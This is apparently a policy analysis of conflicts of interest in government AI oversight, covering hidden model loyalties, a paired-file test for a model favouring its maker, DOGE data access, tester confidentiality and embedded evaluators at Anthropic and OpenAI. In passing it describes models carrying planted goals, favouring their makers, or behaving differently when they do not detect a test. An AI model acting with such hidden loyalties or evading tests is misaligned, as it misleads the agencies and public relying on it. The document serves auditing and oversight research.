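*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the executive branch has its own conflict of interest when it certifies AI for government. It has every reason to catch a model that favours a developer or a foreign state, but none to catch one that favours the president or a senior official. It also has great power over developers through government contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust cases. Even without an order, a developer could guess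 what the administration wanted and train its model accordingly, hoping for faster approval or an advantage in the next contract.

One proposal is for Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which answers to Congress, or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. The proposal also suggests that independent researchers start auditing commercial models in the meantime.

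In 2026 the administration tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole defence industry, which supports FAI's point about power. But that was an open dispute about contract terms. FAI's main precedent, pressure from Biden officials on social media companies to remove posts, didn't involve hidden changes to a product either. The argument therefore shows that an administration could ask for a hidden loyalty, but it doesn't show that any administration has done so.

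Banerjee and Aarne would leave most of the work to the executive branch. They recommend that intelligence agencies test developers' security, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance, that the Department of Homeland Security help developers share information about threats, and that government research agencies fund better methods of detection. This makes sense for the threats they discuss, such as foreign governments and disloyal employees, because the executive branch wants to stop those too. This approach wouldn't help against an administration that wanted the loyalty for itself. A separate evaluator would help, but it would compete with the Commerce Department's testing centre for the same few experts.

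An evaluator under Congress would have its own problems. If one party controlled both Congress and the White House, its leaders might not want an embarrassing report, although the head of the GAO has some protection from a 15-year term. The evaluator would also have to decide what loyalty "to the law" requires when officials and courts disagree about the law.

The most serious difficulty is getting enough access to the model. Dillingham and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. Independent researchers who can only question a commercial model would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty. Being independent also doesn't guarantee an evaluator access. AISI is outside the American executive, but White House pressure still interrupted its access to new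 models in September 2026.

### A test with 400 incident files

An agency can test for simple favouritism without any special access. Suppose it uses a developer's model to rate AI incidents as minor or serious. It takes 400 incident files and makes two copies of each, identical except that one names the model's maker and the other names a rival. The model rates each copy in a separate session so it can't compare them.

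In 312 of the 400 pairs, the model gives both copies the same rating. In 60 it is harsher on the rival, and in 28 on its maker.

The agency can use McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain this. The test needs only the 88 pairs with different ratings. If the name had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The expected result would be 44 each way, with a standard deviation of √88 ÷ 2, or about 4.7. The actual result is 16 away from 44, which is 3.4 standard deviations. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is about 0.00085, or 1 in 1,200, so chance is a poor explanation.

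The agency also needs to know how large the bias is. The difference between 60 and 28 is 32 pairs, or 8% of the 400, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 12.5%. At that rate, the maker would receive about eight fewer "serious" ratings per 100 incidents than a rival would on the same facts. That bias is too large for a model that decides which incidents staff investigate first.

This result still doesn't prove that the model favours its maker, because the rival may have a worse safety record that the model has learned about. The agency should therefore use several rivals and run the same files through another supplier's model. If that model rates the rivals just as harshly, the cause is probably their reputation. Finke and Casper made a similar comparison when they adjusted for how models from other companies treated each story.

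The files should also describe 400 separate incidents. If they describe 20 incidents in 20 versions each, the pairs aren't independent and the calculation overstates the evidence. A small test can't rule out bias. If only 20 pairs had different ratings and they split 13 to 7, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, even though the proportions are almost the same as in the larger test.

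Even a well-designed test would miss several things:

- **Leniency towards every developer.** If the model rates all incidents as less serious than they are, both copies get the same wrong rating. The agency can check for this by having staff rate some of the files themselves.
- **Omissions.** Two summaries can reach the same verdict while one leaves out the most damaging fact. Someone who doesn't know which company each summary names should compare a sample of them.
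- **Recognisable incidents.** If the model knows that an incident happened at OpenAI, changing the name to Google may only confuse it. Unpublished or invented incidents work better.
- **Loyalties that depend on circumstances.** A model could treat all 400 files fairly and behave differently on a subject they don't cover, or when it doesn't detect a test.

The agency also needs a test for grading, in which it changes the labels on identical answers. It should repeat both tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and the contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes.

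### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding company and model names | Favour for the maker, and preference for answers labelled as its own | Writing style or details of an incident can reveal who is involved |
| Using models from several suppliers | Bias that one model has and another lacks | Different models can make the same mistakes |
| Running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download | Unannounced changes, and dependence on a supplier | The model may still favour its maker |
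| Leaving the decision to a person | Mistakes that someone with the original file can see | People tend to trust the model's answer |
| Outside evaluation | Problems the agency lacks the skill or the incentive to find | It is slow, and a search for hidden loyalties needs deep access |

Hiding company names should usually come first because it is easy and has the best experimental support. In Finke and Casper's study, models scored answers without being told which company's model had written each one, and they did not favour their own makers. The agency can restore the names later, for example to check whether a company has had similar incidents before. Hiding names may not work when the agency drafts a rule that would apply to only three or four companies, because the model could infer which ones they are.

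A second supplier is most useful when its model is quite different from the first supplier's. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested a Qwen model on questions that included misleading appeals to authority. The model answered 66.5% correctly alone and 74.0% when another Qwen model checked its work. An OpenAI checker did better than the second Qwen model on three of the four kinds of bias tested. But models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that models may agree because they had similar training. Two developers' models could also both be too lenient about a rule that neither developer wants. It is therefore better to have a person look at the file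 when the models disagree than to treat their agreement as proof.

An open-weight model lets the agency keep the same version for as long as it likes, and running it on the agency's own computers keeps the prompts from the supplier. Neither removes what the model learned in training. DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public, showed more favouritism than Anthropic's or OpenAI's in Finke and Casper's study. Companies often release the weights without the training data, which auditors may need in order to find a hidden loyalty.

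When agencies defend these tools, they tend to start by saying that humans make the decisions. The FDA, for example, has said that its employees, not Elsa, remain in charge. In BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School said that people tend to trust AI systems and that research suggests human review works less well than one would expect. Some Transportation Department staff worried that their job would become proofreading what Gemini wrote. A proofreader may correct a draft's errors without asking why it uses one safety threshold rather than another.

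Human review works better if people form their own view before they see the model's output. In the incident example, staff could first rate 40 of the 400 files, chosen at random, and then compare their ratings with the model's. At half an hour per file, this would take 20 hours. When drafting a rule, officials could decide whom it covers, what it requires and what the penalties are, and then use the model only for the wording.

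Outside evaluation makes most sense for work that many agencies share. One public body could run the paired test on each new version of the main commercial models and give every agency the results, so that each agency doesn't have to learn to run it. It should keep the test files secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. For the few decisions that matter most, such as whether a frontier model's safeguards are good enough, an overseer may not need a model's verdict. AISI tests few enough models that its staff could read the most important transcripts themselves.

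## Protecting government data and competitors' secrets

A company can profit from an agency's information without influencing any of the agency's decisions. A person or model that reads a test transcript gets information that would be valuable to another developer. A tester might judge every model fairly and still tell a friend at her old company when a competitor plans to launch.

### What inside access can reveal

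| Information | Who gains | How the harm might show |
|---|---|---|
| Files on an investigation into a company | The company, which learns what evidence the agency has and who supplied it | Its lawyers answer points the agency hasn't raised yet, or a confidential witness loses a job |
| Rivals' unreleased models and test results | Competing developers and their investors | A competitor brings a launch forward, or fixes a weakness that testers had found in the rival's model |
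| Rules the agency hasn't announced | Companies that can prepare or lobby early, and anyone who trades their shares | A company already complies with a requirement that its rivals are reading for the first time |
| Government data that is useful for training | The developer that trains a model on it | The model repeats facts that appear only in the agency's files |

Most of these signs also have innocent explanations, such as a competitor finding the same weakness on its own, so an agency can rarely prove a leak from its effects.

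Misuse of training data is a partial exception. An agency can plant a few invented records in a database and later ask a developer's model about them. If the model gives an invented person's name along with the invented case number, the data almost certainly got out. If it doesn't, the agency has learned little, because models can't reproduce most of what they were trained on.

### DOGE and Elon Musk's companies

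The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) is the largest recent case of people with industry ties gaining access to government data. President Trump created it on 20 January 2025 and told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. Elon Musk led DOGE in its first months while also running SpaceX, Tesla and xAI. Before DOGE was created, the lawyer Richard Schoenstein warned in Goldman (2024), *Elon Musk’s budget-cutter-in-chief role for Trump is a ‘dangerous combination’*, that Musk could seek contracts for xAI or push the government to crack down on OpenAI and Anthropic.

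Several of the agencies involved regulated Musk's businesses. The SEC had sued Musk that month for being late to disclose his purchases of Twitter shares. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had just adopted a rule to supervise large payment apps, and Musk's company X was planning a payment app. SpaceX engineers went to work at the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses SpaceX's launches.

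GAO, the watchdog that answers to Congress, later tried to find out what DOGE teams could see at six agencies. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), four of them, including the SEC and the CFPB, reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems but didn't provide enough information to show whether team members could view or change personal data. The other two agencies didn't say which systems the teams could use. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, adds that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

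The evidence of basic precautions was also incomplete. The CFPB showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but it gave no evidence for the rest. The Education Department produced signed security rules for five of its six team members. At the SEC, one background check was still under way, and the agency didn't confirm that another, from 2017, had ended favourably, according to GAO.

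GAO had reported in April 2026 on two other agencies. At the Treasury bureau that makes federal payments, a DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems. Because the bureau hadn't fully put its security controls in place, one team member failed to protect information properly. At the National Labor Relations Board, which had open cases against Musk's companies, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had used any system between 16 April and 25 July 2025. That period doesn't cover the main allegation. Daniel Berulis, who worked on the board's computer systems, said that DOGE had gained access in early March and that about 10 gigabytes of data had then left the network. The board denied a breach.

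Courts have disagreed about whether the access was legal. The Privacy Act lets an agency's own staff see personal records if they need them for their work, and the government argued that DOGE staff met this test. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let a DOGE team use Social Security data while a lawsuit continued, and that August an appeals court lifted limits on DOGE's access at three other agencies. But in October 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE access to millions of people's information. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Judge* that the judge found the government's lawyers "barely defend" the access. The plaintiffs are still asking for any copies that DOGE staff hold to be deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

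Agencies gave DOGE wide access and often couldn't show that they had controlled it, but these findings don't establish that anyone took information for one of Musk's companies. GAO was checking security, not conflicts of interest, and the systems at the four agencies handled contracts, grants, staffing and finances. A company that sells to the government could profit from contract data, but access to these systems doesn't show that anyone looked at investigation files. The agencies also can't easily clear the people involved, because that would require records they failed to keep or hand over.

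The White House said in February 2025 that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest. This left Musk to identify his own conflicts, and it did not limit what his staff could read.

### Reports that DOGE used Grok

A related allegation is that DOGE put government data into Grok, xAI's chatbot. In April 2025 one person told Reuters that DOGE had "heavily" deployed Grok, but Reuters couldn't establish how DOGE was using it (*Musk’s DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say*, 2025). The next month, three people said that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok to analyse data, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025). Members of the U.S. House of Representatives, in *Congressional letter to administration on DOGE use of AI*, cited a report that a DOGE staff member who also worked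 for SpaceX had built a Grok-based assistant and hosted it on his own website.

Experts in technology and government ethics told Reuters that xAI might train Grok on government data, and that Musk might see confidential information about contracts at agencies his companies dealt with. Reuters couldn't determine what data went into Grok or how DOGE had set it up. The setup matters because a developer may never receive the data if its model runs on an agency's own servers, whereas an assistant on a private website sends everything through a computer the agency doesn't control.

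The Department of Homeland Security denied that DOGE had pressed its staff to use Grok, and Musk, the White House and xAI didn't comment, according to InnovationAus' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. Reports that Grok was used therefore rest on unnamed sources, and there is no public evidence that xAI trained on government data. According to the same letter, DOGE also reportedly used a chatbot based on models from Anthropic and Meta, so the risk of exposing data to a supplier wasn't limited to Musk's company.

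### A testing body that holds several companies' models

DOGE's access was unusually broad, but even a careful testing body can expose a company's secrets to staff with ties to a competitor. Suppose a former OpenAI engineer at AISI takes no part in tests of Google's models. She may still hear at a team meeting that an unreleased Google model is much better at chemistry than expected, or that its test has overrun by two weeks. Either fact could help OpenAI decide when to launch its own model.

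In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets or confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. The Act punishes only disclosure, so it doesn't cover a government tester who tells nobody but buys shares based on what she saw. A separate ethics rule forbids employees to use nonpublic information for anyone's private gain, and insider trading law may also apply.

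The Act's wording covers ordinary employees only while they work for the government, although it continues to bind people from certain exchange programmes after they return to their companies. If a former tester told her new employer about a rival's model, a prosecutor would probably have to use the law on trade secret theft and prove that she meant to benefit someone other than the secret's owner. A confidentiality agreement that lasts beyond her government job would be easier to enforce. Britain's Civil Service Code already forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave.

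Testing agreements can add to these duties, but little about them is public. In August 2024, the American testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It said they would give it access to major new models before and after release, but it didn't publish the texts. AISI's access agreements aren't public either. Neither body appears to have published a rule on whether a tester who came from one developer may see another's unreleased model.

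A good agreement would name the people who may see the model, or at least exclude anyone with a current tie to a competitor. It would also specify what testers may reuse. They should be allowed to reuse general methods for getting past safeguards, because these are useful on every company's model and banning their reuse would waste much of the testers' skill. But testers should keep the details of how one developer built its safeguards within the team that works on that model.

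Confidentiality rules meant to protect a developer from its competitors shouldn't let it hide bad results from the public. The agreement should allow the agency to publish that a safeguard failed and how serious the failure was, while withholding trade secrets and instructions for repeating the attack.

### The White House's unpublished framework

In 2026, the US government privately discussed the terms for handling unreleased models. On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The White House discussed the resulting process with companies on 4 August but didn't plan to publish it.

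Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Neither article names xAI, but neither gives a full list.

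According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the preview largely left out open-source developers. The framework seems not to cover open-weight models. That could spare their makers some work, but some of them worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Independent researchers and allied governments also had to guess at the framework's contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be one of the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

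Accounts differ on how much of a head start the largest developers had on the White House's AI framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

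The framework seems to cover the right subjects. Axios expected it to include rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Nolan reports that models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. But a developer that wasn't at the meeting can't tell who would see its model, and outsiders don't know whether an official with ties to one company could access a competitor's model.

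The June order reasonably classifies the benchmarks, since secret tests are harder for developers to train their models on. But the framework isn't classified, and the White House could publish its rules on access and conflicts of interest without revealing any test questions. Keeping those rules private also gives an advantage to companies that have read them. They can plan a launch around the review, while a competitor may have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, put it more strongly: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

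The White House still hadn't published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public safety pact. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the pact as focused on independent audits and companies' internal controls. The pact does not replace public rules on how officials handle the companies' secrets.

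### How well information barriers work in banks

Organisations usually try to contain secrets with an information barrier, as ARIA did in its dealings with Anthropic. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had such a barrier while he advised the Pentagon and remained a technical adviser to Google's parent company. According to Goldman, he said in 2018 that his emails were screened so that he wouldn't see anything about Google's business with the Defense Department. Outsiders couldn't check whether the screening worked. Banks offer better evidence about whether information barriers work because they record every trade.

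A bank learns private information about the companies it lends to, and it may also trade shares with its own money. When its lending staff have inside information about a borrower, EU law lets the bank keep trading the borrower's shares only if a barrier keeps that information from its traders. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber tested how well these barriers work in Germany in *Know Your Customer* (2026). They combined loan records with about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as profit warnings and mergers, between 2012 and 2017.

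A bank that knows good news is coming can buy shares before the announcement and sell them afterwards. A bank trading at random would get both steps right 25% of the time. The banks in the study managed 25.7% overall, hardly better than chance. But when unscheduled news moved the share price by more than 2%, a bank was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get both steps right if it was one of the company's main lenders.

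Main lenders' trading advantage appeared only while they were lending and was gone once the loan ended. A better understanding of their borrowers is an unlikely explanation, because expertise wouldn't disappear so quickly. Main lenders also traded well in a second company's shares when that company announced a joint deal with their borrower, but not around its other news. Haselmann and colleagues estimate the extra profit at roughly €400,000 per borrower each quarter. These banks had 11 such borrowers on average, so the total is about €4.4 million per bank each quarter.

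Some of this may have been deliberate. Main lenders built their positions through many small trades, and their advantage disappeared for news that moved the price by more than 10%. Almost all the insider trading cases described in the German regulator's annual reports involved price moves above that level.

Older studies found mixed results. Ivashina and Sun (2011) found that institutional investors who took part in corporate loans earned unusually high returns on shares around major changes to the loans. Griffin and colleagues (2012) examined trades through investment banks that were advising on takeovers and found little evidence that clients or market makers had used what the advisers knew. The German study has the most direct evidence on banks' own trading, but it can't show how much a barrier helps because it includes no comparable banks that traded without one.

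One of its findings is especially relevant to a testing body. Banks tended to close positions that their borrowers' unscheduled news would have hurt. The information may have reached traders through risk managers, who sit above the barrier because they have to see both loans and trades to set limits on each. If risk managers tell traders to reduce a holding just before bad news, the traders learn something even if nobody gives a reason. Direct conversations could also explain the pattern.

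The head of a testing team can reveal confidential results through the way she assigns staff. If she suddenly moves two chemists onto one developer's model and cancels their leave, her colleagues can guess what the early results were. Someone has to see all the results to assign the work, and that person should have no ties to any developer. If the head has such ties, a deputy without them should do it.

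A testing agency will also find it harder than a bank regulator to detect leaks. A leak in conversation leaves no record, and share prices don't move when a developer quietly uses it to change its training plans. But many of the secrets don't last long. A launch date is useless to competitors after the launch, so the strictest limits may need to last only a few months.

### A procedure for a testing body

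1. **Classify the information before it arrives.** The agency should label model weights, unreleased results, launch dates and draft rules separately, because different people need each of them. A single "confidential" label tells staff too little.
2. **Give access only to people who need it.** Suppose 12 testers hold unreleased models from four developers. If everyone can open every model, a leak about one of them has 12 possible sources. If three testers work on each model, it has three. The cost is that fewer people can compare models or cover for an absent colleague, so the teams should share general testing methods with the developers' secrets removed.
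3. **Log what people open, copy and export.** A list of who had permission isn't enough, as GAO found when it tried to work out what DOGE teams had done. The staff whose access the log records shouldn't be able to edit it.
4. **Forbid suppliers to train on the data.** The White House's April 2025 memo on buying AI requires contracts to bar suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without the agency's consent. A contract doesn't help if staff paste files into a tool the agency never bought, so the agency should also block unapproved tools on its network.
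5. **Remove access when someone leaves or changes jobs.** This should happen on the same day, and sooner if a tester reports talks with a developer about a job. Closing an account doesn't retrieve copies, so the agency should prevent downloads of the most sensitive files from the start.
6. **Review the logs.** A person with no ties to the developers should look for testers who opened files outside their assignments, exported an unusual amount or searched for a former employer's rivals. A monthly sample is manageable for a small team, with a full check whenever someone leaves for a developer.

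A very small agency may not have enough staff to assign different testers to each developer's models. If one of its four testers comes from a developer, the agency can still withhold competitors' launch dates and unreleased results from her and let her work on models that are already public. She can test those models for flaws without learning much that her former company couldn't learn by using them.

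## Separating oversight from promotion, purchasing and company staff

An agency can screen its testers and log every file they open, and still go easy on a company because of its other duties. A department has little reason to want testers to find a serious flaw in a developer's AI model if it is trying to persuade that developer to build a data centre, or has just bought the model for its staff. Governments have sometimes dealt with such conflicts by splitting an agency, but they have also let company employees do part of the overseer's work.

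### Two agencies that split

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and decide whether the stations were safe. By the early 1970s some of its scientists were complaining that managers had played down doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and promotion.

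Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which isn't surprising because many of its staff had come from the agency it replaced. After the accident, the NRC stationed inspectors at every plant, and the industry set up its own institute to inspect and compare plants. No American power reactor has had such a serious accident since, but the split can't fully explain this, because Three Mile Island happened after the split and before these other reforms.

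The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. The department's inspector general reported that an inspector in one Louisiana office examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Within a month the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the service split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

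New rules on well design and safety management followed, but in 2016 GAO found that the restructuring hadn't fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the safety bureau investigated incidents and enforced its rules. There has been no comparable blowout in American waters since 2010, which proves little, because the previous one was off Santa Barbara in 1969. If such disasters happen about once every 41 years, the chance of 16 quiet years is roughly two in three even if nothing improves. (One interval is a very rough basis for a rate.)

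The split also left the industry's influence over the service's rules in place. Many of those rules had adopted standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry. An AI overseer could have the same problem after any reorganisation if it kept using benchmarks and pass marks that developers had written.

### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

In 1996, Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote aviation and told it to concentrate on safety. But the FAA relied heavily on manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it selected, paid and managed these employees itself. The FAA delegated about a third of the plane's certification plans to them at first and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

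The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down on a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators for the House transportation committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay Boeing classed as potentially catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, 39% of those who answered perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

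Delegation doesn't explain the whole failure. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA about the software. It might have deceived full-time government engineers too, if they had done the work instead. FAA managers had also sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it, and banned companies from interfering with those employees. In 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing safety certificates for some individual planes, but only in alternate weeks, with government inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. Alternating is a good way to return work to a company because the regulator can compare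 the two sets of results.

An AI overseer delegates in the same way whenever it accepts a developer's own test results, and a small overseer has to do this for most tests. It should still set the pass marks itself and run the tests that depend most on judgment. It should also give the developer's testers a way to contact it without going through their managers. The four Boeing employees had no clear duty to report what they knew, and an AI overseer could include such a duty in its testing agreements.

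### Examiners who work inside banks

American bank regulators put their own staff inside the companies they oversee, roughly the reverse of letting company staff into the agency. Teams of examiners work year-round at the largest banks, where they can read internal reports and question employees. The obvious danger is cultural capture, in which examiners who see bankers every day come to think like them.

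After the 2008 crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, and his 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and feared speaking up. One supervisor thought an on-site team had begun to show signs of capture within three weeks. The report is frank evidence from inside a regulator, but it relies on what people remembered after the crisis and doesn't compare resident examiners with visiting ones.

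The problem may have continued after the report. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed hired in 2011, alleged that it fired her for refusing to soften a finding that Goldman Sachs had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was right.

Keeping examiners at a distance also has drawbacks. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a federal bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail. Nearby examiners had apparently been learning something useful or restraining the banks.

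The best evidence on who should conduct examinations comes from *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi. Federal and state regulators take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. Both use the same rating scale, so differences in how they rate the same bank are unlikely to come from the bank itself. Federal regulators lowered ratings almost twice as often as state regulators did. Banks were also more likely to fail where state regulators were more lenient.

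Agarwal and colleagues found that state regulators gave more weight to the local economy and that some had fewer resources, but found no sign that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. The finding about the local economy supports the case for separating oversight from promotion better than any of the agency splits, because it suggests that concern for local business can make an honest regulator more lenient. It is only an analogy for AI, where a national government may care about its leading developers as much as a state cares about its banks.

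Evidence on rotating individual staff comes from accounting. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China required more corrections to company accounts in a lead partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the next partner's first year. The departing partner seems to work harder when a successor is about to look at the files. An AI testing team could get some of this benefit by having a new tester repeat part of the last one's work. Rotation loses less useful knowledge in AI than in many industries because knowledge of a particular model goes out of date quickly, but a team with only two experts in biological weapons can't rotate them often.

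### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar. These evaluators come from private organisations, but they show what a government examiner stationed at an AI developer might see and what the company might try to withhold.

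Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Testing a finished model just before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. A tester who sees only the final model also can't check how a company monitors the models it uses internally. The argument is sound, although Apollo, which tests models for scheming against their developers, would gain work from such programmes.

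Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the qualities the company looks for in evaluators, including that they hold no equity in it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail.

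| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | The company's commitment | An agreement for a six-week pilot |
| Who decides what they see | The regulator, within its legal powers | Anthropic, which gives broad access | OpenAI, which rules on each further request |
| Payment | Fees that the law requires from banks | None for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None, though OpenAI pays for computing |
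| Publication | Examination findings mostly stay confidential | METR publishes, after redactions | Transluce publishes, after redactions, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |
| Who can end access | Only a change in the law | Anthropic | OpenAI, by not agreeing to a second phase |

METR can tell the public far more than a bank examiner can, but it cannot make Anthropic act, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

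Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But broader redaction terms applied to METR's first big report from inside the company, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

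Access still produced findings that outsiders couldn't have reached. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

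This public disagreement counts against the harshest criticism of the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, too small and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

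The criticism about size is also fair. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, and says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But like AISI, it depends on the company for access.

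The redactions soon caused a dispute with Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the missing material could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's reason justifies keeping the material from competitors, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping it from a committee that offers to keep it secret. A regulator with legal powers to demand documents wouldn't need the company's agreement.

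OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings, including those on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will have a chance to act on the findings, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

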